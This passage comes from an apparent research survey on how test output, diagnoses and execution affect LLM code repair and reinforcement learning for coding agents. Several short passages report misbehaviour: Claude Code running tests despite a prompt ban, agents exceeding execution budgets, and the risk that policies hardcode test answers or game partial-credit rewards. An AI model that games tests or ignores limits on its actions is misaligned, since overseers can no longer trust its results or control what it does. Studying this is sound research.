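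GPT-4o-mini wrote both kinds of advice. It had seen the correct solution when it wrote the expert advice, so that advice may contain part of the answer. It had not seen the solution when it wrote the ordinary advice, which did worse than the minimal message. Feedback from pylint, a code checker that analyses a program without running it, also did worse. In one example from the paper, a call passed too many arguments to a function. The test traceback showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. Pylint reported unused arguments instead, and the model fixed those but left the error in place. More text can therefore lower the repair rate if it draws the model's attention to the wrong part of the program.

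Mixed feedback combined the test output, the checker's report, the minimal message and the expert advice. It beat expert advice alone by only 0.7 points, and on SWE-bench it scored 2 points lower.

The researchers also let the models continue for three rounds, with a new report after each failure. Averaged over the five models, the advantage of test output over the minimal message grew from 3.0 points in the first round to 6.0 in the third on HumanEval, from 5.3 to 8.7 on CoderEval, and from 5.6 to 7.4 on SWE-bench. Each test report describes the latest program's failure, while the minimal message never changes. However, as in Menet and colleagues' experiment, the same tests supplied the feedback and determined the score, so some of this advantage may come from fitting to those tests. The study also didn't compare repair with fresh samples, so it doesn't show whether the models would have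 done better to discard the faulty programs and start again.

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated the single-round comparison on the HumanEval and CoderEval tasks. Test output beat the minimal message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's gain came entirely from CoderEval, and on HumanEval it did 0.6 points better with the minimal message.

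### A predicted faulty line

Test output describes a failure but may not show where the fault is. *FLARE* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small separate model that predicts the faulty line. This model uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to each piece of its program, because language models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes. The researchers trained it on 10,504 faulty programs with the first wrong token marked. On 100 failed LiveCodeBench programs, its top-ranked line was the faulty one 67% of the time.

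They tested how much the prediction helped GPT-4o-mini, which had up to five rounds to repair its code. Only visible tests supplied feedback, and hidden tests decided the final score. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved 44.0% of the tasks without repair, 50.3% with test results, 50.9% with the predicted line and 54.9% with both. On BigCodeBench, the corresponding figures were 36.2%, 53.8%, 50.4% and 58.5%. Adding the line to the test results raised the score by between 4 and 5 points on each benchmark (eight of the 175 tasks on LiveCodeBench), even though the line was often wrong.

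The researchers then allowed ten candidate revisions per round and kept the one that passed the most visible tests. With test results alone, repair scored 58.3% on LiveCodeBench and 59.5% on BigCodeBench. Ten fresh samples did better, at 63.4% and 62.0%, even though repair could run for five rounds. Adding the predicted lines raised repair to 65.1% and 69.7%. Part of this gain may come from more varied prompts, since each of the ten revisions then addressed a different suspicious line.

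In a training environment, this kind of hint has the unusual advantage of revealing nothing about the tests, because the small model picks the line using only the program and its token probabilities.

### A judge's verdict against a diagnosis

Deng and colleagues compared a contest judge's feedback with a written diagnosis on 30 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. For each problem, the open-weight models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B started from the same eight programs and could revise each one up to eight times. In the barest condition, the model saw only its previous code. In another, it also saw the official verdict and a score for the subtasks solved.

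For the conditions with richer feedback, the researchers trained a reviewer called Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model that can run code but cannot see the official tests. Arbiter gives its own verdict and diagnoses the suspected fault. The judge scored up to eight revisions of each program, and the table shows the best score out of 100, averaged across programs.

| Feedback | Qwen: easy | Qwen: medium | Qwen: hard | GPT-OSS: easy | GPT-OSS: medium | GPT-OSS: hard |
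|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 69.5 | 52.4 | 9.5 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| Previous code only | 93.6 | 59.8 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Judge's verdict and score | 98.1 | 64.7 | 17.4 | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Reviewer's verdict and diagnosis | 100.0 | 69.0 | 20.1 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |

The judge's feedback added 0.8 to 7.0 points over revision without feedback, and the diagnosis added another 1.1 to 4.3. Most of the improvement over the starting programs came from revising repeatedly and keeping the best result, which the models could do without reading any feedback.

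With a single submission, the conditions are harder to compare because they allow different numbers of revisions. With the judge's feedback, the model revised its program once. Without feedback, it revised the program eight times and submitted the last version. With the reviewer, it submitted the first version that the reviewer accepted. On the easy problems, Qwen scored 68.9 with the judge's feedback, 52.4 without feedback and 95.6 with the reviewer's diagnosis. The eight revisions without feedback made Qwen's starting programs worse, but they raised GPT-OSS's score from 73.8 to 88.1, higher than the 80.7 it scored after one revision with the judge's feedback.

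Arbiter can also write a short program that generates an input on which the candidate program should fail. Giving the model this generator instead of the diagnosis lowered scores in ten of the twelve combinations of model, difficulty and submission limit. Giving it both did not consistently raise scores above those with the diagnosis alone. This is a weak test of how useful a failing input is, because the model received the generator's source code without the correct output. The reviewer also supplied no generator in about half of its reviews for Qwen and nearly three quarters for GPT-OSS, often because it had accepted the program.

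Besides describing a failure, the diagnosis can do part of the repair, like the expert advice in Dai and colleagues' study. Three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses and found that 163 correctly identified a bug. Of these, 82% pointed to the code responsible and 54% also stated what the correct behaviour should be. The diagnosis also uses extra computation, which Deng and colleagues did not equalise between the conditions. Feedback from human experts has had a similar effect. İşcan cites Olausson and colleagues' finding that it improved repair at an equal budget.

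The researchers also tried the method on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. A gold medal required 361 points, and GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected 385 with the reviewer and 335 with the judge's feedback. However, the method started from 50 programs per target when it used the reviewer and only ten per problem when it used the judge, because each piece of official feedback used up a submission.

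### When detail helps

Stronger models lose less from seeing their failed programs. Verma compared the placebo with fresh sampling for Qwen and DeepSeek models of different sizes. The weakest model, which solved 20% of the tasks at the first attempt, scored 13.8 points lower when shown its failed program. The strongest, which solved 71%, scored 1.9 points lower. A stronger model's failed program is more often a good place to start.

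It is less clear that stronger models also gain more from failure details. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of test output over the minimal message was largest for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, at 6.7 points. But GLM-4-Plus, the weakest, had the second-largest advantage, at 5.9.

The age and size of the models limit all these results. Both placebo studies used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues' models date from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment that isolates the predicted line used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Deng and colleagues used newer open-weight models, but none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on repair.

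Detailed feedback also needs to show the failing case in a form the model can use. Lalonde and colleagues extended their comparison to 50 Java programs with planted logical errors. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 with the minimal message and 41 with test output, a difference well within chance. Unlike pytest, the Java tests did not normally print the expected and actual values when they failed, because they checked only whether a condition was true. The researchers suggest this as one reason the output didn't help. Another may be that GPT-4o-mini had planted the errors itself, which could have made them easy to recognise.

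How much feedback helps depends on the kind of task too. Yao and colleagues also compared Self-Debugging, which combines test results with the model's own explanation of its code, with ten fresh samples on five models. On BigCodeBench, Self-Debugging did better for four of the five. GLM-5.1, for instance, solved 68.5% of the tasks with Self-Debugging and 57.8% with fresh samples. On LiveCodeBench, fresh samples did better for all five models, but they used about five times as many tokens as Self-Debugging, so that comparison favours sampling. Adnan and Kuhn found the same split with execution traces. They cite work by Kunhao Zheng and colleagues in which repair over several turns could do worse than repeated sampling on contest problems, and they say the difficulty of such problems lies in understanding them.

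Yao and colleagues analyzed 418 programs that their full method failed to fix, and the results support this explanation. In 253 of them, the model could not find the right algorithm or carry out the necessary reasoning. Another 77 involved long chains of changing values, where fixing one step often broke a later one. In the remaining 88, the model had misread the task. For example, one problem asked about merging whole bags of stones, but the model used a method that assumes any individual stones can be picked. Such an error isn't confined to a single line, and an expected output can reveal it only if a visible test happens to catch it.

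## Working without running the code

An environment can keep expected answers out of the feedback by returning nothing from its tests. How much the model can still find out depends on what else it is allowed to run.

If no code runs before submission, the model that wrote `days_in_month` can check it only by reading the code and the task description. With a Python interpreter, it can call `days_in_month(1900, 2)` and get 29, but the output doesn't show that 29 is wrong. The model can also write a test, which will catch the mistake if the model applies the Gregorian rule and expects 28. But if it treats every fourth year as a leap year, it will write `assert days_in_month(1900, 2) == 29`, and the faulty program will pass.

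Running the program shows what it does. The model can also write a test for what the program should do, but if it has misread the task, the test may be wrong too.

### Simulating a program by reading it

A model that cannot run its program has to simulate it, and small errors add up, as in Adnan and Kuhn's example of 50 steps at 98% accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines *horizon length* as the first step at which the chance of a faultless run drops below a threshold, normally 50%. With independent errors, even 99.9% accuracy per step gives a horizon of only 693 steps, so the model would get a loop over a thousand items wrong more often than not. Real errors are not independent, because one wrong value can spoil everything computed from it. The annotators for *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) found failed simulations that carried an early miscalculation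 forward. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same rapid decline on puzzles with simple steps, even when the model has the overall plan.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested how well models predict a program's behavior without running it, using 400 cases built from Python and C++ programs. GPT-5.6, the strongest model tested, predicted the final output correctly for 93.0% of the shorter runs and 77.0% of longer runs of the same programs. It predicted the values of variables partway through the longer runs correctly about 65% of the time. With reasoning set to the minimum, its accuracy on final output fell to 46% for the shorter runs and 33% for the longer ones. The longer inputs also changed which branches the programs took and how large the answers were, so length may not explain the whole gap between shorter and longer runs.

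Models can be poor at predicting crashes too. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered the inputs of short Python functions and asked models for the result. When the new input caused an exception, GPT-5 Nano identified the correct exception 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 15%. The prompt asked for a completed assertion, which may have encouraged the models to invent a return value. Even so, running the function once would have shown the crash, without any test from the graders.

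These results don't directly show how many tasks a model would fail. A model can detect that the century rule is missing, for example, without computing the length of any month.

### What the environment gains

A model that cannot run code receives no error messages or test output that could reveal what the tests contain. Letting it run only its own code does not reveal the tests either, as long as it cannot access the test files. The output then depends on the program and an input the model chose, so it gives no further information about the answers the graders expect. The reward still depends on the tests, so training can still fit the model to them.

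Running the code also takes a lot of resources when the task is to fix a bug in a large codebase, because the code needs the right language version and all its dependencies. Training systems usually package these in a separate container for each task. The containers take up storage, are slow to set up and need special privileges to manage, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Many codebases are never packaged this way. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, collected more than 180,000 bug-fixing tasks, of which about 13,500 came with a container.

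In reinforcement learning, banning execution during the episode removes only part of this overhead, since the environment must still run the final program to compute the reward. *SWE-World* (2026) also removes that final run. One trained model predicts what the agent's commands would have returned, and another scores the finished patch, so the policy learns from predictions that may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues instead keep real execution and reduce its overhead by using lightweight isolated workspaces in place of containers.

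### Bug fixing with and without test runs

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much running code helps coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop. The 200 tasks were the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, two selections from the same collection of GitHub bugs. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every task under five conditions, for 3,000 attempts in all.

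In the prohibited mode, the prompt included an instruction not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. The agent could still use plain Python for short commands. Two other modes gave the agent a budget of one or three points, where each test run used 1 point and each script used 0.3. A fourth allowed unlimited runs but included a reminder that they use resources, and the last set no limits. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

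| Agent and benchmark | Prohibited | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents' average solve rate was 1.25 percentage points higher with unlimited execution than with execution prohibited. Of their 400 pairs of attempts, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of prohibiting execution to 4 points in favour of allowing it. A large benefit from execution is therefore unlikely for these agents on these tasks, but a modest one is possible.

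Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban, attempting about 0.8 test runs per task. About half of those attempts returned a usable pass or fail, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified tasks with software that blocked the test commands. Claude Code then solved 63% of them, compared with 67% when it could run code without limit.

Under the ban, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took 48–54% less time to run. Codex used only 1–14% fewer tokens, and its running time fell by 8% on Lite and stayed the same on Verified.

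The budget modes are harder to interpret because two agents didn't keep to them. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code attempted more than six per task and OpenCode more than eleven. Lin and colleagues suggest that OpenCode did best in this mode because less test output filled its context. But on Lite, OpenCode attempted more runs with a budget of one than with no limit (12.9 against 10.7 per task), so the cap itself can't explain its performance.

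With unlimited execution, the commercial agents changed their code after a test run in 49.2% of cases (67.5% for Claude Code and 31.0% for Codex). A run that led to no change may still have confirmed a correct patch, but the agents' checks were poor evidence of correctness. Some tasks failed in both the prohibited and unlimited modes even though the agent had run a check after editing. In these tasks, at least one check had passed in 81.2% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. These shares need some caution because a single pass at any point counted, even on a test unrelated to the bug. The paper also bases Claude Code's figure on 84 failed tasks, although it reports that the agent failed only 69 of the 200 with unlimited execution.

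Ludwig and colleagues found a much larger benefit from execution. They ran the same models with and without it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results of three passes. With execution, MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 69.5% to 80.2%, Qwen3-Coder-Next from 56.9% to 71.3%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B from 59.4% to 69.6%. Gaps of 10 to 14 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The two experiments used different models, and Ludwig and colleagues' no-execution setup was stricter because it ruled out Python altogether. Models that reason at length before answering may also need execution less, which would fit the large effect of reasoning on output prediction, but neither experiment tested this.

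Execution could look less useful than it is if a model has memorized the public fixes and so doesn't need to run anything. Lin and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Coder, whose training data predates SWE-bench Verified, gained nothing from execution either. But Verified is a selection from older public fixes, so the model could have seen them in training. Qwen2.5-Coder also solved so few tasks that a benefit would be hard to detect.

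### Agents that will have a shell

Coding agents in ordinary use can run any command in a shell, and they do so often. In 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task, and averages for particular agents and models ranged from 2.0 to 18.7. A policy that never runs code during training gets no practice at choosing what to run or reading the results.

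One approach is to train without execution first and add it later. Ludwig and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 300,000 recorded attempts made without execution, then 13,000 made with it. The resulting model solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained only on the 13,000 solved 55.7%. The attempts without execution also used about 40% fewer tokens than those with it. But the two-stage model had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that leaving out execution was an advantage. Both models were also trained by imitation, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning without execution would do.

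Another of their results gives the objection some support. The two-stage model gained only 4.5 points from being able to run code, while Qwen3-Coder-480B, the model it had learned to imitate, gained 10.2. Training mostly on attempts without execution may have left the two-stage model less able to use a shell, but its smaller size could also explain the smaller gain.

A policy can have a shell without having the graders' tests. A developer who asks an agent for a new feature usually has no finished test suite for it. An environment that lets the policy run its own code and tests but withholds the graders' feedback is therefore closer to ordinary use than one that prints expected answers. It must also keep the policy from finding the graders' test files through the shell.

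### Self-written tests as feedback

Agents often use tests to look at values. Chen, Peng and colleagues examined the test files that five models wrote while fixing bugs (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). All five wrote more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per task.

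The researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. GPT-5.2 went from almost never writing them to writing them on nearly every task when encouraged, but it solved 359 of 500 tasks both times. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and used 49% fewer input tokens when discouraged. None of the four differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. The agents could still run existing tests and short commands, so the experiment provides little evidence about a complete ban on running code.

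A self-written test can replace the graders' feedback only if its expected answer is right. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four older models write ten tests for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP. Between 77% and 90% of the expected outputs were correct, but only 44% to 59% of the test suites were correct throughout.

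The models then had two rounds to revise their programs. They received either a verdict or the details of a failure (the input, expected output and actual output). The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved.

| Model | First attempt | Correct tests: verdict | Correct tests: details | Own tests: verdict | Own tests: details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
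| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

Failure details helped more than a pass/fail verdict when the tests were correct, but did more harm when the models had written the tests. A wrong expected output gives the model a specific false target, and on easy problems, programs that failed a self-written test were more often correct than faulty. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, where more of the programs were wrong, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when given verdicts from its own tests.

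Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried showing the models their programs' intermediate values without any expected output or verdict. This raised all four models' scores on LiveCodeBench, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds.

Newer models write better tests. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% of SWE-bench Verified without test feedback, 85.7% with a test it had written and 89.7% with feedback from the graders' tests. Qwen3.5-35B solved 61.2% without test feedback, 57.3% with its own tests and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 wrote a test that failed on the original bug and passed on the correct fix for 87.8% of tasks, compared with 22.2% for Qwen. Further training raised Qwen's rate.

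Tao and colleagues had each test written in a separate session that did not include the patch. An agent that overlooks empty lists while fixing a bug is likely to overlook them again when it tests the fix. A separate session makes this less likely, although the agents in both sessions can still misread the task in the same way.

Even good self-written tests can miss much of what the graders check. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the graders' tests raised it to 73.4%. The graders' tests both gave the feedback and determined the score, as in Menet and colleagues' experiment. Tao and colleagues suggest that coverage matters too, since a typical Pro task has three failing tests that the fix must make pass, compared with one on Verified, and each self-written set targeted a single behaviour. Asking for more tests may not help. In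 *SWE Atlas* (2026), which checks whether a model's tests catch deliberately broken code, the better models wrote fewer, more targeted tests.

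## Training a model to use failure reports

Most of the repair experiments described so far used models with fixed weights, which can use a failure report only as well as their earlier training allows. Reinforcement learning can improve that skill. The environment shows the model the report partway through an episode and rewards the final program.

### From the report to the weights

When the leap-year task allows two attempts, the policy first writes the program that fails on February 1900. The environment adds the report "expected 28, got 29" to the conversation. The policy then writes a second program, and the probability of each token now depends on the task, the first program and the report. If the second program passes the hidden tests, the episode earns a reward of 1.

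The training algorithm then makes the tokens that the model wrote more likely. It skips the report's tokens because the environment produced them. For the second program, the update makes the century rule more likely after a report of this kind, and over thousands of episodes the model learns to respond to reports. The same update also makes the faulty code in the first program more likely given the task alone, even though the reward came from correcting it.

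### Sharing credit between attempts

*Credit assignment* means working out which of the policy's choices led to the final result. A single pass/fail reward makes this hard. Suppose the policy plays four episodes of three attempts each, and one episode succeeds. If GRPO treats each episode as one long output, every token in the successful episode gets +0.75, including those in its two failed programs. Every token in the other episodes gets −0.25, even if one of their programs fixed a crash before the next one introduced a new fault. These errors tend to average out, because useful steps appear more often in successful episodes, but this takes many episodes.

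Rare success causes a further problem. If each episode succeeds 2% of the time, all eight episodes in a group fail about 85% of the time. Their rewards are then identical, so the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO. If failure reports raise the success rate to 10%, the share of groups without a success falls to 43%. A report can therefore help training just by making success more common. Some of the methods below also use the report to decide which program or token to credit.

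### RLEF

The later methods build on RLEF, which Gehring and colleagues introduced in October 2024. They trained Llama models on CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems. After a failed attempt, the model received the expected and actual output or a traceback for every failing public test. It got a positive reward only if its final program passed both the public and the private tests.

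CodeContests also prints its public tests in the task description, so the policy had their expected outputs before it wrote anything. The reports added the program's own output or the place where it crashed. RLEF's results therefore provide little evidence about the risk of revealing new answers.

Gehring and colleagues divided the credit using PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict the final reward from the conversation so far. Each program's credit is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that program. Suppose the predictions before three attempts are −0.6, −0.5 and 0.5, and the episode ends with a reward of 1. The three programs then receive credits of 1.6, 1.5 and 0.5. The last prediction might have risen because the report showed a fault that is easy to correct, in which case correcting it earns less credit. But the first program still gets the most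 credit even though it failed, so the predictions only partly solve the problem. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.0% of the test problems when the second network made one prediction per program, compared with 13.7% when it made one per token.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with up to three programs per problem, written either independently or as a first attempt and two revisions.

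| Model | Independent, before training | Independent, after | With feedback, before training | With feedback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback hardly helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one. After training, the smaller model did worse in independent attempts but much better with feedback, so its gain came from revising its answers. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 25.3% of problems in independent attempts and 24.3% with feedback. The paper's text gives the larger trained model's score as 38.0% instead of 40.1% and doesn't explain the difference. Either score was a record in 2024, but current models are far stronger.

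Gehring and colleagues also tried imitation. They collected 313,639 successful episodes from the 70B model and trained both models to copy the final programs, but neither model improved on the test problems.

They also trained the 8B model without any execution feedback. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, barely more than before training and 5 points fewer than with feedback. Because the model always had to write three programs, it lost the verdict and the chance to stop as well as the text of the reports, so the 5-point gap reflects all three losses.

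Another experiment trained models with true reports, then tested them with unrelated ones. Whenever a program failed, the model received a report on someone else's faulty solution to a different problem. The episode still ended once a program passed the public tests, so the model could tell whether its program had passed. With unrelated reports, the models repaired far fewer errors. The chance that a single episode ended in a correct program fell, and the drop was larger when more attempts were allowed. The chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeded fell only slightly, which suggests that the models instead tried a variety of programs.

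This shows that the trained models used what the reports contained. It doesn't show how much worse they would do with only a bare verdict, because an unrelated report can mislead a model, not just leave it uninformed. A neutral placebo like those of Verma and İşcan would have separated the two effects.

### Credit for a useful failure

A program that fails can still lead to a good repair, for example by exposing an edge case that the task description doesn't mention. *MURPHY* (2025) changes GRPO so that such a program can earn credit. For each training task, the policy writes eight programs. The environment runs them and returns each failed program with its report to the policy, which writes eight separate revisions. This produces a tree with up to 64 revised programs.

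Each program's own reward $r(v)$ is the share of tests it passes. The method then works backwards from the revisions. In the version that performed best, a program $v$ with revisions $C(v)$ gets

$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)\Big),$$

which is the best score that it or any of its revisions reached.

Suppose program A passes 60% of the tests and so do all of its revisions. Program B passes only 20%, but one of its eight revisions passes everything, while the other seven stay at 20%. The rule above gives B 1 and A 0.6, so training favours B even though A's own score is higher. An alternative rule averages a program's own score with the mean score of its revisions. B's revisions average 30%, so B gets 0.25 and A still gets 0.6.

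Taking the maximum gives B the same reward as a program that was right the first time, even though one success in eight may be luck. Tao and colleagues train agents to fix bugs in existing codebases, and they avoid this problem by rewarding early success more. A correct first patch earns 1.5 and a correct revision earns 1.0. A patch that passes the visible test but fails the full test suite earns 0.2, and one that fails the visible test earns 0.1.

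The comparison method in *MURPHY* gave the policy the same kind of reports but applied each episode's final reward to every program in that episode. Both methods used 1,000 training problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within three attempts. Feedback came from visible tests and the final score from hidden ones.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Shared final reward | MURPHY |
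|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, HumanEval | 46.0 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MBPP | 29.6 | 33.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HumanEval | 80.1 | 82.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MBPP | 53.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, HumanEval | 93.5 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, MBPP | 70.9 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

Better credit assignment may not explain all of MURPHY's advantage. The comparison method started from 72 programs per task and continued each failed one separately, whereas MURPHY compared eight revisions of the same failure. Comparing the maximum and average rules on the same kind of tree is a cleaner test. For OLMo-2, the maximum beat the average by 10.4 points on HumanEval and 5.3 on MBPP. For the smaller Qwen model, the difference was only about 1 point on each.

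Some of the improvement came from better first attempts rather than better repair. On HumanEval, OLMo-2's first attempts improved by 8.3 points, while its results after three attempts improved by 6.2. The smaller Qwen model's results on MBPP are clearer evidence of learning to revise, because its first attempts improved by only 1.3 points and its results after three attempts improved by 8.1.

During training, the policy received detailed reports that gave the number of tests passed, the result of each test and any error messages. The same tests determined the reward, so a program with hardcoded answers could have earned the maximum reward. The final evaluation used different problems and hidden tests, so memorised training answers cannot explain the gains. But the researchers did not measure whether the training made hardcoding more common or vary the content of the reports.

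### One stored step at a time

Running complete episodes during training is slow, because the model being trained has to finish each program before the environment can report on it. Chen and colleagues, whose environment shows one failing public test after each failure, developed a faster method called COBALT. A reference model first generates 16 episodes per problem, with up to three programs in each. The researchers keep episodes with at least one correct program, drop problems that are too easy, and cut the remaining episodes into partial conversations.

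During training, the policy reads a stored conversation, including the earlier programs and reports, and writes only the next program, which the environment scores immediately. Earlier attempts don't need to be credited, because the policy being trained did not write them in that step. Unlike in MURPHY, a failed program therefore gets no extra reward for producing an informative report.

The justification is that an ideal programmer can recover from any bad program on the next attempt, if necessary by starting again. Verma's results on anchoring showed that real models are less flexible. Keeping only episodes where the reference model eventually succeeded makes this assumption more realistic.

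The stored conversations also come from another model or an older version of the policy. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let $J$ be the average reward per attempt when the policy plays full episodes, $\pi_1^*$ the best policy for full episodes and $\pi_2^*$ the best one for stored steps. Then

$$J(\pi_1^*) - J(\pi_2^*) \le 2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta},$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts and $\eta$ limits how far the policy's probabilities may move from the reference model's, measured as a KL divergence. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the limit is informative only if the right-hand side is below 1. With three attempts, that requires $\eta$ to be below about 0.008. The training used only a light penalty on such movement, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

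The feedback gave the failing input with its expected and actual output, and only hidden tests counted towards the reward. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed, but the models learned to keep writing partly correct programs, so the researchers changed the main reward to 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for passing at least half. A program that passed 90% of the tests then earned 0.2 instead of 0.9. A smaller bonus rewarded improvement over the best earlier program in the conversation.

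COBALT raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved after up to eight revisions from 22.7% to 31.7% for DeepSeek's R1-Distill 8B and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 8B. Ordinary training on single attempts produced part of this gain, reaching 27.7% and 34.7% by itself. When the researchers applied COBALT to Qwen3 after that training, its first attempts improved by 1.0 point and its final programs by 3.3 points, so most of the additional gain came from revision.

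COBALT also did better at revision than two methods that run full episodes. After three revisions, Qwen3 solved 34.9% with COBALT, 33.1% with the method from *Beyond Binary* and 30.5% with multi-attempt GRPO. On first attempts, it solved only 26.8% with COBALT, compared with 29.1% with the *Beyond Binary* method and 28.4% with GRPO. Chen and colleagues estimate that COBALT needed about 17 seconds per training example on four GPUs, compared with 27 seconds on eight for the *Beyond Binary* method.

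The COBALT experiments did not test how the gains depend on the amount of feedback. They changed the feedback's content only by inserting wrong expected outputs, which COBALT-trained models often followed.

### Learning from a report without a second attempt

Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation method needs no revised program during training, because it compares the model's token probabilities for the failed program with and without the report. If $x$ is the task, $f$ the report and $y_{<t}$ the program up to position $t$, the credit for a possible next token $\hat y_t$ is

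$$A_t(\hat y_t) = \log \frac{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In the leap-year program, the token that matters most is the one just after `year % 4 == 0`. Suppose the model gives `else` a probability of 0.8 and `and` a probability of 0.1 without the report, but 0.2 and 0.7 with it. The credit is then −1.39 for `else` and +1.95 for `and`, while tokens unrelated to the fault get values near zero. Training can therefore correct one expression without penalizing the whole program. But if the report makes the model more likely to write `if year == 1900`, training also makes the model more likely to write it without the report.

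The model acting as the teacher can also read a correct program that the policy wrote for the same task. The standard prompt includes the failure report only if no such program exists, which is exactly when all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from GRPO. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, self-distillation raised Qwen3 8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

This is the only method discussed here whose developers trained models on several kinds of correct feedback and compared the results. The table shows the results after 60 training steps.

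| What the teacher read besides the task | Teacher's accuracy before training | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure report | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Failure report and correct program | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Failure report, correct program and failed program | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Using reports together with the model's own correct programs scored 5.7 points higher than using the correct programs alone. Reports alone reached 39.9%, no better than GRPO's final result, although GRPO had trained for longer. Including the failed program lowered the result by 3.8 points and made the teacher three times as likely to write a program that produced the same report, which fits Verma's finding about anchoring. The experiment did not compare verdicts, expected outputs and tracebacks, so it does not show which part of the report helped.

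The choice of tests complicates the comparison with GRPO, because training used a random half of the tests that determined the final score, apparently on the same problems. The reports followed the style of LeetCode, a coding site whose wrong-answer reports include the expected output. Self-distillation could therefore learn from test answers that GRPO did not receive, which may explain some of its 7.6-point lead. Leaked test answers are unlikely to explain the whole lead, because self-distillation also beat GRPO, by 70.2% to 66.6%, on science questions and tool use, where the teacher was given only the model's own successful answers.

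A model can start learning from reports before its first success. The researchers trained the model on nine very hard problems, one at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation had a 53.2% chance of solving a problem, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for an ordinary conversation with feedback. At the start, the model solved almost none of these problems, even with a report in its prompt. The researchers included only problems that at least one of the three methods could solve, so the percentages don't apply to hard problems in general.

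The method depends on the model already being able to interpret a report. It did only slightly better than GRPO with the smaller Qwen3 models, and worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Does training need the same detail as deployment?

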